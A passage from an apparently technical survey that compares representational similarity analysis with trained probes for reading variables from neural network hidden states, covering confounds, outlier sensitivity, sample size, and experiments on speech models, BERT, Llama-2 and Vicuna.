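The penalties determine how costly each readout is. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, instead restrict which maps from one representation to another are allowed. They build on the theory of usable information by Xu and colleagues, in which the information available to an observer depends on the predictors the observer may use. With Gaussian errors of a fixed size, their score from one representation to another is

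1 − (mean squared error of the best allowed map) / (variance of the second representation).

The similarity score is the fraction of one representation's variance that a map from the other can reconstruct, taking the lower value of the two directions. Allowing more maps can never lower the score, because the old maps are still available. Linear maps with a constant shift therefore always score at least as high as rotations with a single change of scale.

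The directed score can measure either sense of holding information in the two-unit layer, accessibility or prominence, depending on which maps are allowed. Let the second representation be the slope label, with a column of zeros added so that it has two units. An unrestricted linear map measures accessibility, and without noise it reconstructs the label perfectly from the layer and scores 1. To measure prominence, the map is limited to a rotation with one change of scale. The score is then b²/(a² + b²), or 0.1 when a = 3 and b = 1, because the map can't shrink the length signal without also shrinking slope. This score equals slope's share of the squared distance.

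Almudévar and Ortega tested their theory on 58 trained image-recognition models, which gave 12,459 comparisons between layers. For the simpler, fully connected networks, they compared standard similarity measures with their score for rotation and scaling. CKA (R² = 0.937) and RSA (0.912) followed that score closely. SVCCA, a version of canonical correlation that first discards low-variance directions, followed it less well (0.650). They call these measures "empirical proxies" for usable information, since the evidence is a correlation and not a proof.

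They also tested whether similar representations support the same task. They trained a small map, or stitcher, from a layer of one network to a layer of another, and measured how accurately the second network's remaining layers classified images from the converted hidden states. Good performance in one direction didn't guarantee good performance in the other. The two layers above would show the same asymmetry, because a map can discard slope to produce the length-only layer but can't recover slope from length alone.

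When the similarity score was close to 1, the stitched network almost always kept more than 95% of the original accuracy. Many pairs with low similarity also kept that much, because representations can differ in everything irrelevant to a task and still support it equally well. With the same models and images, stitching usually preserved accuracy better for 20 broad categories than for the 100 narrower classes within them.

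Only perfect similarity guarantees agreement on every task. The length-only layer can reconstruct 90% of the variance of the layer with length and slope, but none of the slope. Such failures may not have appeared in the image networks because the test used classes the networks had learned to distinguish, which probably account for much of the variation in their later layers. A variable that accounts for little of the variation would be a harder test. Almudévar and Ortega didn't study transformers, so it is unclear how closely the same measures would agree on language models.

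### Methods that learn a distance

Each penalty also corresponds to a way of measuring the squared distance between hidden states,

d_ij = (h_i − h_j)ᵀA(h_i − h_j),

with A = G⁻¹. Ordinary RSA sets A to the identity matrix. Whitening calculates A from the hidden states, without using labels. A third option is to learn A from the labels, which combines RSA's comparison of pairs with a probe's fitted weights.

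*A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) did this for grammar. In a dependency tree, each word is linked to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. The probe learns a matrix B such that the squared distance ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² matches this number, so A = BᵀB. For a model with 1,024 units, B can have more than a million weights. To turn the predicted distances back into a tree, the method connects all the words with links of the smallest possible total length.

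On newspaper sentences, the method placed 82.5% of links correctly with the best layer of the larger BERT model and 77.0% with ELMo. Linking each word to the next gave 48.9%, and passing ELMo's word vectors through a random, untrained layer gave 59.8%. Limiting the transformed space to 64 or 128 dimensions barely reduced accuracy. The distances that encode grammar therefore occupy a small part of the space, so a similarity measure that weights all units equally could easily miss them.

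White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, replaced the squared distance with

2 − 2 exp(−‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² / 2σ²),

which comes from a Gaussian kernel and needs no extra weights. Using a multilingual BERT, they placed more links correctly in all six languages they tested. The figure rose from 57.96% to 62.77% for English and from 48.52% to 56.96% for Tamil. They conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its grammatical knowledge nonlinearly.

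The formula doesn't support that conclusion. For any fixed B, the new distance increases whenever the old one does, so both rank all pairs of words in the same order. The tree depends only on this order, so the linear probe with the same B would produce the same tree. The gain must come from training, which found a better B. White and colleagues observe that the Gaussian distance levels off for distant words, so training concentrates on close ones. This fits their finding that the rank correlation between predicted and true distances fell in three of the six languages.

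Other hybrids fit the hypothesis to the hidden states instead. Feature-reweighted RSA weights the features used to compute one similarity matrix so that it better matches a second. Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Metric-Learning Encoding Models Identify Processing Profiles of Linguistic Features in BERT's Representations*, point out that the result may not be a valid distance. For example, it can be negative. They record which features differ between two sentences in a list Δ of zeros and ones, then fit a matrix W so that ΔᵀWΔ matches the squared distance between the hidden states, requiring W to give valid distances. Entries off the diagonal of W can represent interactions between features, but their experiments used only the diagonal. In that case, the method is close to the regression on several hypothesis matrices described earlier, with a penalty and no negative weights.

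The table arranges these methods by what they fit. Its last column shows the result each method would give in the noise-free layer with a = 3 and b = 1, if any penalty is close to zero.

| Method | What it fits | Result for slope |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | Nothing | Score of 0.11 |
| RSA after whitening | Scale of each direction, without labels | Score of 0.71 |
| Metric-learning encoding model | Weights on features, to match hidden-state distances | Weight of 4, against 36 for length |
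| Structural probe | Weights on units, to match label distances | Exact match |
| Linear probe | Weights on units, to match labels | 100% accuracy |

A structural probe can ignore the length unit, so it measures accessibility. A metric-learning encoding model must account for all the distances between hidden states, including those due to length, so it measures prominence even though it has fitted weights.

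Jalouzot and colleagues applied the encoding model to BERT, using template-based sentences such as "He smiles" and "Who smiles?". Linear classifiers identified the four leading features perfectly at every layer, but the features' contributions to the distances changed considerably with depth. The difference between statements and questions had the largest effect throughout, the effect of tense peaked at layer 5, and the grammatical person of the subject became significant only from layer 7. In an untrained BERT, the contributions stayed nearly constant across layers. The four features ranked in the same order in 25 more copies of BERT trained from different random starting points.

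They describe the classifiers' perfect scores as a limitation of probing, because a classifier may detect a feature by relying on correlated features. But the scores may be correct, since each feature could be accessible at every layer while its prominence changes. They also suggest that features with large effects on distance matter more to later computation, although they didn't test this by changing the hidden states. *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (2024) uses a later version of the method to compare language models. This version includes interactions between features and fits the rank order of the distances instead of their values, so its weights no longer depend on the overall scale of the hidden states.

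## Whether a method without trained parameters is safer from error

Fitting weights can reveal a variable that ordinary RSA barely detects, so an analyst needs a reason not to fit them. Yousefi and colleagues argue that trained probes run a greater risk of fitting spurious correlations or memorising properties of the probing dataset. In their view, RSA avoids this risk because it uses the model's activations directly.

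The argument combines two problems with different causes. A probe memorises because it has weights to adjust, while a spurious correlation comes from the prompts and is present whether or not a method trains weights. Both methods use the same activations, so the only relevant difference is that a similarity-based method has no trained weights, which protects it only from memorising.

Having no trained parameters does protect RSA from overfitting. A probe with more units than prompts can fit even random labels, while RSA gives random slopes a score of about zero on average. The analyst can therefore use all 256 prompts without setting any aside for testing. But a held-out test set can also detect a probe that has only memorised its labels, so RSA's main advantage over a properly tested probe is that it needs less data.

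### Confounds in the prompts

In the earlier example, 90% of steep prompts were long and 90% of shallow ones were short. This imbalance made the results of both methods misleading, but it affected RSA more. With a = 3 and b = 1, it raised the RSA score for slope from 0.11 to 0.70, while raising a probe's accuracy on the noisy version of the layer by only half a point. A permutation test doesn't help, because the hidden states really are related to the slopes, through length.

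Comparisons between two networks have the same weakness. Suppose one layer encodes only length and another only slope. The CKA between them is 0 with balanced prompts but 0.64 with the 90% imbalance, although the layers encode different variables. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues say that RSA has produced contradictory findings, particularly in comparisons of primate vision with deep networks. A related workshop paper, *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, notes that networks with high RSA scores are often described as good models of biological vision but fail to account for most vision experiments in psychology. Its explanation is that two object classifiers can easily obtain high RSA scores.

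The line prompts may contain a confound of this kind. Yousefi and colleagues' sample prompt includes the points (0.86, 22.2) and (0.44, 13.8), which lie on a line with slope 20. Prompts about the same line draw their y-values from the same range, and each extra point adds more similar numbers. A layer that encoded only the size of the printed numbers could therefore match the slope hypothesis better as the number of points grew, which is the trend they reported. The first layer showed no such rise, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation.

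If the analyst has measured the confound, regression on competing hypothesis matrices can separate it from the task variable. For confounds that nobody has measured, it is better to change the prompts. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, developed a method for this called counterfactual RSA. They first compute the distances between ordinary sentences in model A,

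D_ij = d(f_A(x_i), f_A(x_j)),

where f_A(x_i) is model A's hidden state for sentence i. In model B, they measure the distance from each ordinary sentence to an altered version of every other one,

D′_ij = d(f_B(x_i), f_B(g(x_j))),

where g makes a controlled change, such as altering the meaning while keeping most of the words. They correlate the two tables and subtract the result from the ordinary RSA score. If the models agreed only because both respond to shared words, a change that keeps the words should hardly lower the correlation.

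Wu and Khosla applied this to 16 models, including BERT-style encoders, GPT-2 models and more recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. Agreement fell most when they changed logical scope, meaning which part of a sentence a word such as "not" or "every" applies to. It fell considerably less when they changed syntax, who did what to whom, or discourse structure. High agreement on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence that two models represent those finer distinctions alike.

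A similar test for slope would change a few digits to make a steep line shallow, while keeping the length, format and range of the numbers the same. If the layer encodes slope, the hidden state should move towards the hidden states of other prompts with the new slope.

### The analyst's choices

RSA fits no weights, but the user must still choose the layer, pooling, scaling, distance and hypothesis matrix. The choice of hypothesis matrix alone can change the score greatly. Suppose a layer encodes eight evenly spaced slopes as positions along a line, and nothing else. If the hypothesis matrix contains squared differences in slope, the RSA score on squared distances is 1. If it records only whether two slopes differ, the score is 0.32. Someone who saw only the lower score might conclude that the layer mostly encodes something else.

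Choosing an analysis after seeing the results adds a risk of false positives. Five layers, two kinds of pooling, three distances and two ways of scaling give 60 possible analyses. If their results were independent and no layer encoded slope, there would be a 95% chance that at least one passed a test at the 5% level. Analyses of the same prompts are correlated, so the true probability would be lower, but still well above 5%.

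Picking the best of 60 scores is a mild form of fitting to the labels. It can capture at most log₂ 60, or about six, bits of information about them, whereas a probe on 4,096 units can fit all 256 bits of a random steep-or-shallow labelling. This somewhat supports the argument for RSA, though the difference is one of degree. But few papers report the number of analyses tried, while the number of weights in a probe is easy to check.

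Fixing the analysis in advance removes the problem without fitting anything. An analyst who wants to explore can choose the layer on half of the prompts and report its score on the other half. The analyst can also shuffle the slopes, compute all 60 scores and record the highest, repeating this many times to see how high the best of 60 can get by chance.

Such choices have affected the prominent claim by Huh and colleagues (2024) that language models' representations become more alike as the models become more capable. According to Wu and Khosla, when Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected for layer width and for selecting the best-matching layers, the trend with model size largely disappeared for global similarity measures but persisted for measures that compare which inputs are neighbours.

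An RSA score also depends on which pairs of sentences it includes. Wu and Khosla found an average score of about 0.53 between models on ordinary web text when they used all pairs. The score fell to about 0.31 when they kept only pairs in which one sentence was among the nearest 20% of the other's neighbours in either model, and to about 0.10 with the nearest 0.5%. The broad layout of the sentences was similar across models, but which sentences were close together was much less so.

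The average score for how alike two models are was 0.48 across varied sentences, 0.50 within groups of sentences that shared a meaning, and 0.33 within groups that shared a grammatical form. A single score therefore depends on both the pairs and the sentences the researcher selects.

### Dominant units and outlying prompts

Distances can depend heavily on a few units. Suppose 4,095 units in a layer have a standard deviation of 1 and one has a standard deviation of 64. That one unit contributes slightly more to the average squared distance than all the others together, since 64² is 4,096. If it is unrelated to slope, RSA can fail to detect slope even when many other units encode it.

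Following Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), Yousefi and colleagues standardised the hidden states before computing cosine similarities, so that "rogue dimensions" would not dominate. Standardising subtracts each unit's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so in a layer with 4,096 units it estimates 8,192 numbers from the data. Because it doesn't use the labels, it can't memorise them.

Standardising can also make a score worse. In the earlier layer with 1,000 added noise units, it quadruples each noise unit's contribution to the squared distance and slightly shrinks slope's, so the RSA score for slope falls from 0.09 to about 0.02. A high-variance unit can be a nuisance or the best evidence in the layer, depending on what it encodes, and standardising treats both cases alike.

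A single prompt can have as much influence as a single unit. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, analysed what happens to CKA when some of the hidden states in a copy of a layer move away from the rest. If one prompt out of n moves very far, the CKA between the layer and its copy approaches about

(1/n) × (‖h‖² / average ‖h‖²) × √D,

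where h is that prompt's original hidden state, measured from the layer's average, and D is the layer's effective number of dimensions. In the two-unit layer with a = b = 1 and 256 prompts, D is 2 and the limit is about 0.006. Yet the other 255 hidden states are identical in the two copies.

The same outlier would reduce an ordinary RSA score for slope to about zero, because its distances to the other 255 prompts would be far larger than the rest, and about half of those prompts have the same slope. A probe could give no weight to the direction in which the prompt had moved. Rank correlation, which Nili and colleagues recommend for other reasons, also limits the outlier's effect, because fewer than 1% of the 32,640 distances involve the outlier and their ranks have an upper limit.

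Rank correlation gives less protection when many prompts move. Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 points from each of two separate 1,000-dimensional cubes and moved one cube away from the other. Every point kept its position relative to the others in its cube, and a flat boundary could still separate the cubes, but CKA between the original and shifted arrangements quickly fell below 0.2. Versions of CKA with a Gaussian kernel also dropped, except for one that responded only to very short distances.

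### Too few prompts

With small samples, an RSA score can be wrong even without noise. The table shows the score for slope in the noise-free two-unit layer, with equal numbers of prompts in the four clusters.

| Prompts per cluster | a = 3, b = 1 | a = b = 1 | a = 1, b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.41 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.99 |

The score is negative because no two prompts match in both slope and length when each cluster has only one prompt. Two prompts about lines with the same slope must differ in length, so their squared distance is 36 when a = 3. For prompts with different slopes, the squared distance is 4 if their lengths match and 40 if they don't, an average of 22. Prompts with the same slope therefore appear less alike than prompts with different slopes, although the layer encodes slope perfectly. Regression on both hypothesis matrices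 corrects this, even with only four prompts.

The diagonal entries that inflate CKA have an even larger effect in a comparison of two layers. If each layer has 4,096 units of independent noise, their CKA over 256 prompts is about 0.94. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that the score for unrelated data approaches 1 as the ratio of units to samples rises. The paper corrects this with a debiased version, which can be negative, like a correlation.

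The number of samples needed depends on the measure. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared image models on subsets of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Most versions of CKA stabilised at ten images per class, or 10,000 in total. A version that emphasised short distances needed more, because it depends more on details of individual images.

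Whitening fails when units outnumber prompts, which is one case of a general limit. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues) shows that representations with more dimensions than data points cannot be meaningfully compared by any measure that is unaffected by invertible linear transformations, as fully whitened measures are.

### Similarity scores and what networks do

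Researchers have also checked similarity measures against differences in what networks can do. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested CKA, Procrustes distance and projection-weighted canonical correlation on BERT. The last of these gives more weight to the directions that matter more to a layer's activity.

In one experiment, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with those of lowest variance, and trained linear probes to tell positive from negative film reviews. They considered a change in a similarity measure detectable if it exceeded the typical distance between two copies of BERT trained from different random starting points. CKA reached this threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the components, when the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing would give 50%). Procrustes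 distance reached it at about 85% of components, with accuracy at 70%, and projection-weighted canonical correlation at about 55%, with accuracy at 75%.

Projection-weighted canonical correlation, the most sensitive measure, had the opposite fault. It put layer 7 of one copy of BERT further from layer 7 of a second copy than from any other layer in the first copy. Ding and colleagues suggest that canonical correlation gives too much weight to unimportant components, which random initialization affects most. So whitening makes a measure sensitive to faint variables, but also to differences that hardly affect probe accuracy.

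They then measured how well each distance tracked differences in performance. The table shows rank correlations.

| What varied | Measure of performance | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start and layer | Probe accuracy, reviews | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Random start and components deleted | Probe accuracy, reviews | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning run | Accuracy on sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
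| Pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

No measure was best in every row, and none was very useful in the last two. The first two rows use a trained probe as the standard of comparison, so the evidence that a similarity measure works depends partly on the method it is supposed to improve on. The third row avoids this circularity by using the accuracy of the whole model instead.

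*ReSi* (2024), a later and larger benchmark, includes a test of whether similarity scores track differences in accuracy between models. The later edition of the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) covers these results and reports that none of more than 20 measures was consistently best when compared with accuracy and two measures of disagreement between predictions.

Davari and colleagues deliberately changed the CKA between an image classifier's layers. They retrained the network with a loss that pushed CKA towards a chosen pattern while keeping the outputs close to the originals. Accuracy was 85.9% in the original network, 85.5% after retraining to make all layers look alike, and 85.4% after retraining to make them all look different. They also produced similarity maps resembling a Christmas tree and a goblin while keeping accuracy above 85%. In the network whose layers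 had been made to look alike, they found that training had moved a group of images from one class away from the rest.

These networks were built to produce misleading CKA scores, and Davari and colleagues say some of the problematic changes may not occur in many applications. They recommend caution mainly when the training procedure is unknown, as with many models that researchers download. But outliers also arise unintentionally. Davari and colleagues cite Nguyen and colleagues (2022), who found that a few dominant images caused the high similarity between later layers of large networks.

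A more recent paper, *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, argues that standard alignment scores cannot distinguish networks that share circuits from networks whose combined outputs only look the same. It finds that a small, unrepresentative group of units can produce similar decoding results. This objection applies to trained decoders as well as similarity scores.

### Easy features dominate the distances

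RSA can also give a low score to a variable that the network computes perfectly. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* describes small networks trained to report two features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd or even. The networks reported both with perfect accuracy on new examples.

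Lampinen reports that in the last layer before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for around 5%. By the formula in the previous section, a score comparing this layer with the hard feature can't exceed about 0.10. But the network's output is a linear readout of this layer, so a linear probe could in principle recover both features equally well.

Adding or subtracting a feature's direction flipped the network's answer for that feature and left its answer for the other feature the same unless the change was very large. So the network used both features. The hard feature needed a smaller change because its two values were closer together.

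Part of the gap came from the order in which the network learned the features. Training it on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still dominated. The other cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways that are not linear transformations of each other, which spreads the feature's variance over more directions. Training on the hard feature first and also counting every pattern of its four inputs eliminated the gap.

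As a result, RSA between networks was misleading. Two networks trained on the same kind of hard feature could appear less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy features. Cosine distance gave qualitatively similar results, so the problem is not specific to Euclidean distance.

The bias also appeared in transformers, where features that came earlier in the model's output tended to be represented more strongly. However, residual image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. Small networks trained with moderate dropout and Adam, a common optimiser, also represented the harder feature slightly more strongly by the end of training. An analyst therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that complex features are always represented too weakly.

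Training a readout doesn't always remove the bias. The researchers also trained new classifiers on the hidden states to predict a label that both features predicted equally well. When the features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. A probe trained on confounded prompts may therefore rely on a prominent nuisance variable rather than a faint task variable. A probe's insensitivity to prominence can help only if the prompts separate the two variables.

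Lampinen doubts that another readily available similarity measure would solve the problem. Ignoring variance would introduce another large bias, because many directions contain only noise. In the two-feature network, for example, at most two dimensions of the layer can affect the output, but whitening would give every other direction the same weight.

### Remedies that bring back fitted quantities

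One remedy that neuroscientists use against noise is the cross-validated distance. It needs two independent measurements of each condition, h and h′, and replaces the squared distance with

(h_i − h_j) · (h′_i − h′_j).

Independent noise in the two measurements cancels on average. In the layer with 1,000 added noise units, two prompts with the same slope have an average squared distance of 501, but their expected cross-validated distance is 0. Raising every pair's distance by the same amount doesn't change an ordinary correlation, so cross-validation matters most when some prompts are noisier than others. Running a language model twice on the same prompt gives essentially the same hidden state, so the second measurement has to come from a differently worded prompt with the same slope and length. Anything the two versions share, including a confound, still affects the cross-validated distance.

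The table lists what each remedy estimates in a layer with 4,096 units.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Numbers estimated | Fits to the labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardising | Dominant units | 8,192 | No |
| Whitening | Dominant directions and overlap between units | About 8.4 million variances and covariances | No |
| Regression on slope and length hypotheses | Confounds the analyst has measured | 3 coefficients | Yes |
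| Cross-validated distances | Noise that inflates distances | None, unless combined with whitening | No |
| Altered prompts | Confounds in wording | None | No |
| Analysis fixed in advance | Choosing the best result | None | No |

The number of estimated values is a poor guide to the risk of memorising the labels. Whitening estimates millions of values but can't memorise the labels because it doesn't use them. The regression fits hypotheses built from the labels, but its three coefficients are too few to memorise 256 slopes. If an analyst instead adjusts a weight for each of the 4,096 units until the distances match the slope hypothesis, the method can overfit as a probe does, so it also needs held-out prompts. Schütt and colleagues designed their statistical tests to handle hypotheses with adjustable parameters and to support conclusions about stimuli beyond those in the experiment.

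## Experiments that ran both methods on the same model

The two-unit layer shows how a probe and a similarity score can disagree about the same hidden states, but not how often they disagree in real networks. Several studies have applied both methods to the same network. Their results need careful interpretation because, in some studies, the two methods did not have the same inputs or test the same hypothesis.

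### Phonemes in speech models

Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*, looked for phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, in three networks that take recorded speech as input. Two were trained to transcribe speech, one a transformer and the other a recurrent network. The third, a recurrent network of similar design, was trained to match photographs with spoken captions. The researchers ran every analysis on each trained network and on a copy of it with random weights.

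They also varied how much speech each vector covered. For single frames, which last a few milliseconds, a logistic regression predicted the current phoneme from one hidden state. RSA compared the cosine similarity of two frames with a hypothesis of 1 for the same phoneme and 0 for different phonemes. For whole utterances, they averaged the hidden states over time. A linear probe then predicted which phonemes occurred anywhere in the utterance, while the RSA hypothesis was the similarity of two phoneme sequences,

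1 − (edit distance) / (length of the longer sequence).

The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other. "Cat" and "cap" differ in one of three sounds, so their similarity is 2/3.

On whole utterances, both methods gave clearly higher scores to the trained networks than to the untrained ones, and in the recurrent networks this gap appeared in the first recurrent layers. On single frames, RSA scores were low in every network and hardly differed between trained and untrained copies. The frame-level probe's scores differed clearly between the trained and untrained transformer but barely between the trained and untrained recurrent networks. Chrupała and colleagues point out that, from this probe alone, they would have concluded that training has little effect on how recurrent networks encode phonemes.

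They suggest that frame-level RSA was weak because of range restriction. Few pairs of frames share a phoneme, and a correlation with a very unbalanced yes-or-no variable tends to be small. Suppose pairs that share a phoneme are one standard deviation more similar than other pairs. If half of all pairs shared a phoneme, the correlation would be 0.45. With 40 equally common phonemes, only one pair in 40 would, and the correlation would be 0.15.

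This can explain the low scores but not why RSA failed to separate trained from untrained networks. If the difference in an untrained network were half a standard deviation, its score would be 0.08, about half the trained network's 0.15. Phonemes may also have had little effect on the distances between frames, which could instead reflect the speaker's voice or the neighbouring sounds.

Moving from frames to utterances increased the amount of speech, but it also changed the RSA hypothesis from yes-or-no to graded and made it depend on the order of the phonemes, which the utterance-level probe ignored. Chrupała and colleagues acknowledge this difference. They also checked whether captions that sound alike simply describe similar pictures. When they accounted for picture similarity, hidden-state similarities in the top layers of the caption-matching network still helped to predict phoneme similarities.

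A further version replaced plain averaging with a weighted average whose weights were trained to improve the score, so even RSA had trained parameters. The results were generally more erratic than with plain averaging.

### What an untrained network controls for

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any score it gets comes from its input and architecture. Most of the untrained networks in the speech study scored well above zero, and some scored close to the trained ones.

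The recurrent networks did especially well on single frames. In simplified form, a recurrent layer computes

h_t = f(W x_t + U h_(t−1)),

where x_t is the input at time t and W and U are matrices of weights. Even with random weights, each hidden state mixes the current sound with earlier ones, which can make phonemes easier to read. Engineers have long exploited this by training a readout on a random recurrent network. A random transformer mixes information from all time steps in its first layer instead, and its frame-level probe score stayed flat with depth.

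Averaging over time reversed the advantage because the random recurrent networks' hidden states largely cancelled out, leaving vectors near zero with little information. The wide gap between trained and untrained networks on whole utterances is therefore partly due to the information that averaging removes from the untrained ones, and not only to what training adds.

A high score on an untrained network also doesn't show that the trained network ignores the variable. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, a linear readout could recover the easy feature from the last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy before training, yet the trained network used this feature. The untrained baseline tests whether training made a variable more accessible or more prominent, not whether the trained network uses it.

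Later work has used trained networks as baselines too. *Lost but not erased* (2026) studied speech models that learned one language and then another, like a child adopted abroad. The lower baseline was the RSA correlation between models of the first language and models of the second, and the upper baseline was the correlation between separate models of the second language. If a model that had switched languages correlated with the first-language models above the lower baseline, the researchers counted this as a trace of the forgotten language.

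An upper reference point of this kind is not a true maximum. Lampinen notes that two systems can compute the same feature in ways that produce incompatible patterns of activity. Low similarity between them may then come from these differences rather than from noise.

### Subjects and pronouns in BERT

In *Picking BERT's Brain*, Lepori and McCoy (2020) used RSA to test whether BERT's hidden state for a verb reflects the verb's subject more than a nearer noun. They generated about 1,860 sentences such as "The doctors by the cars are ugly", where "doctors" is the subject but "cars" is nearer to "are", and took the verb's hidden state from BERT's last layer.

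The hypothesis matrices used GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. One hypothesis joined the verb's GloVe vector to the subject's, another joined it to the other noun's, and a null hypothesis used a random noun that was not in the sentence. A second set of sentences put the other noun in a relative clause, and two more sets tested whether a pronoun's hidden state reflects the noun it refers to.

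| Hidden state | Correct noun | Other noun in the sentence | Random noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb, prepositional phrase | 0.524 | 0.478 | 0.440 |
| Verb, relative clause | 0.667 | 0.651 | 0.600 |
| Reflexive pronoun ("himself") | 0.717 | 0.696 | 0.663 |
| Ordinary pronoun ("him") | 0.726 | 0.715 | 0.691 |

The random-noun scores are high because every hypothesis includes the verb or pronoun itself, and "is" and "are" have different hidden states. The differences within a row are therefore the useful quantities. In the first row, the subject scores 0.084 higher than the random noun, and the other noun scores 0.038 higher.

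Position could explain the results for verbs, since the subject always comes first, but not the results for pronouns. The correct noun scored higher both for "himself", which refers to the second noun, and for "him", which refers to the first.

All differences had p-values below 0.001, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Lepori and McCoy drew 100 samples of 200 sentences and counted how often one hypothesis beat the other. The samples were not independent, because each sentence appeared in about 11 of them. With enough samples, even a tiny difference would become significant. The test supports a consistent difference within these sentences, but gives less evidence about other nouns or sentence patterns.

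They also trained probes for the same purpose, without success. Each probe received the GloVe vector of one word joined to BERT's hidden state for the verb, and was trained to predict whether the word was the subject. In the first set of sentences, five of the six candidate words are not the subject, so always predicting "no" gives 83% accuracy. The probe reached 83.2% accuracy but identified only 0.3% of the subjects. The other probes, including those for pronouns, also did no better than this baseline.

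The design of the probe is enough to explain this failure. Write g for the candidate word's vector and h for the verb's hidden state. Logistic regression gives the word a score of

u·g + v·h + c,

where u and v are fitted weights and c is a constant. Within a sentence, v·h is the same for every word, so the verb's hidden state can raise or lower all the scores together but can't change their order. If the probe ranks "doctors" above "cars" in the example sentence, it must also do so in "The cars by the doctors are ugly", where "cars" is the subject.

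If every pair of nouns appears equally often in both orders, the best fit gives the verb's hidden state no weight. It assigns each noun a probability of one half and every other word a probability near zero. The probe then gets five words in six right whether it labels both nouns "yes" or both "no". This would happen even if BERT's hidden state contained an exact copy of the subject's vector, because finding a match requires multiplying the two vectors, and the probe only adds their separate contributions.

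A bilinear probe does multiply them. It gives the word a score of

gᵀMh + c,

where M is a fitted matrix. If h contained a copy of the subject's vector, M could select that copy, and the score would measure how well the candidate matches it. With 300 numbers in g and 768 in h, M would have 230,400 weights. The training set had only about 8,900 examples, so the researcher would need to restrict M, for instance to a low rank.

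A simpler test would train one probe to name the subject from the verb's hidden state alone and another to name the other noun. But Lepori and McCoy doubted that probes could settle their question, because both nouns might be recoverable to some degree. Their hypothesis was about which noun the hidden state reflects more, and RSA measures this more directly than probe accuracy does. The failed probes still don't show that RSA is more sensitive.

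### Lines and activities in Llama-2 and Vicuna

Yousefi and colleagues used both methods on their prompts about lines. They scored five layers of Llama-2 70B and Vicuna 13B with RSA. They also trained a logistic regression to identify which of the eight slopes a prompt used, and averaged its accuracy over ten random splits into training and test prompts.

Both scores rose with the number of points in the prompt in every layer except the first. The models also predicted the missing y-coordinate more accurately, and their prediction error was lower where the probe was more accurate. Since all three results improved with more points, their correlation does not show that a better representation of slope caused the better predictions.

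RSA and the probe agree on the trend, but both used the same prompts, pooled vectors and labels, so a confound such as the size of the printed numbers could have affected both. The experiment also used only 256 prompts. If these were divided evenly among the seven possible numbers of points, each score would be based on about 37 prompts, with fewer than five per slope.

In the second task, the models had to read a short text and ignore distractions. For example, a prompt might state that Patricia is reading and Joseph is swimming, that Oliver is doing the same as Patricia, and that Oliver is Joseph's neighbour. The model then has to identify what Oliver is doing. Yousefi and colleagues used only RSA to compare hidden states before and after adding a worked example to the prompt.

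The example improved both models' answers. It also increased the match between hidden states and a hypothesis that grouped prompts by the activity in the correct answer. The match with a hypothesis based on the person in the question increased significantly only in Vicuna. When the researchers combined the two hypotheses and tested five layers, the match increased in several layers of Vicuna but only in layer 60 of Llama-2. They compared the correlations using a test that assumes independent observations. Pairs of prompts are not independent, so some of these results may be less certain than reported.

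Two prompts with the same answer also share words, such as "baking a cake". A layer that recorded only which words occurred would therefore partly match the activity hypothesis, and Yousefi and colleagues report no control for this. Shared words can't easily explain the increase after the worked example was added, because the original text stayed much the same. But in their sample prompts, adding the example also added the labels "Question" and "Answer", so the format changed too.

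A second hypothesis matrix that groups prompts by the distracting activity could provide the missing control, because two prompts about Joseph swimming share words whether or not swimming is the answer. If the worked example raised the match for the correct activity but not for the distracting one, the models would more likely be selecting relevant information. Lepori and McCoy's comparison with the other noun works the same way.

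An appendix reports a probe for the correct activity, but does not give its results before and after the worked example. Both the probe and the model's answers became less accurate when the prompts contained two or three people's activities instead of one. With only one activity in the prompt, the probe could succeed by recognising the words.

*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) controls for surface text. It compares the accuracy of probes across 40 sets of sentences with how similar the sets are in length, vocabulary and hidden states. Accuracy correlated with similarity. The paper uses regression to remove similarity's contribution and concludes that the probes still detected a general signal of grammaticality.

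### The same reasoning in prose, code and mathematics

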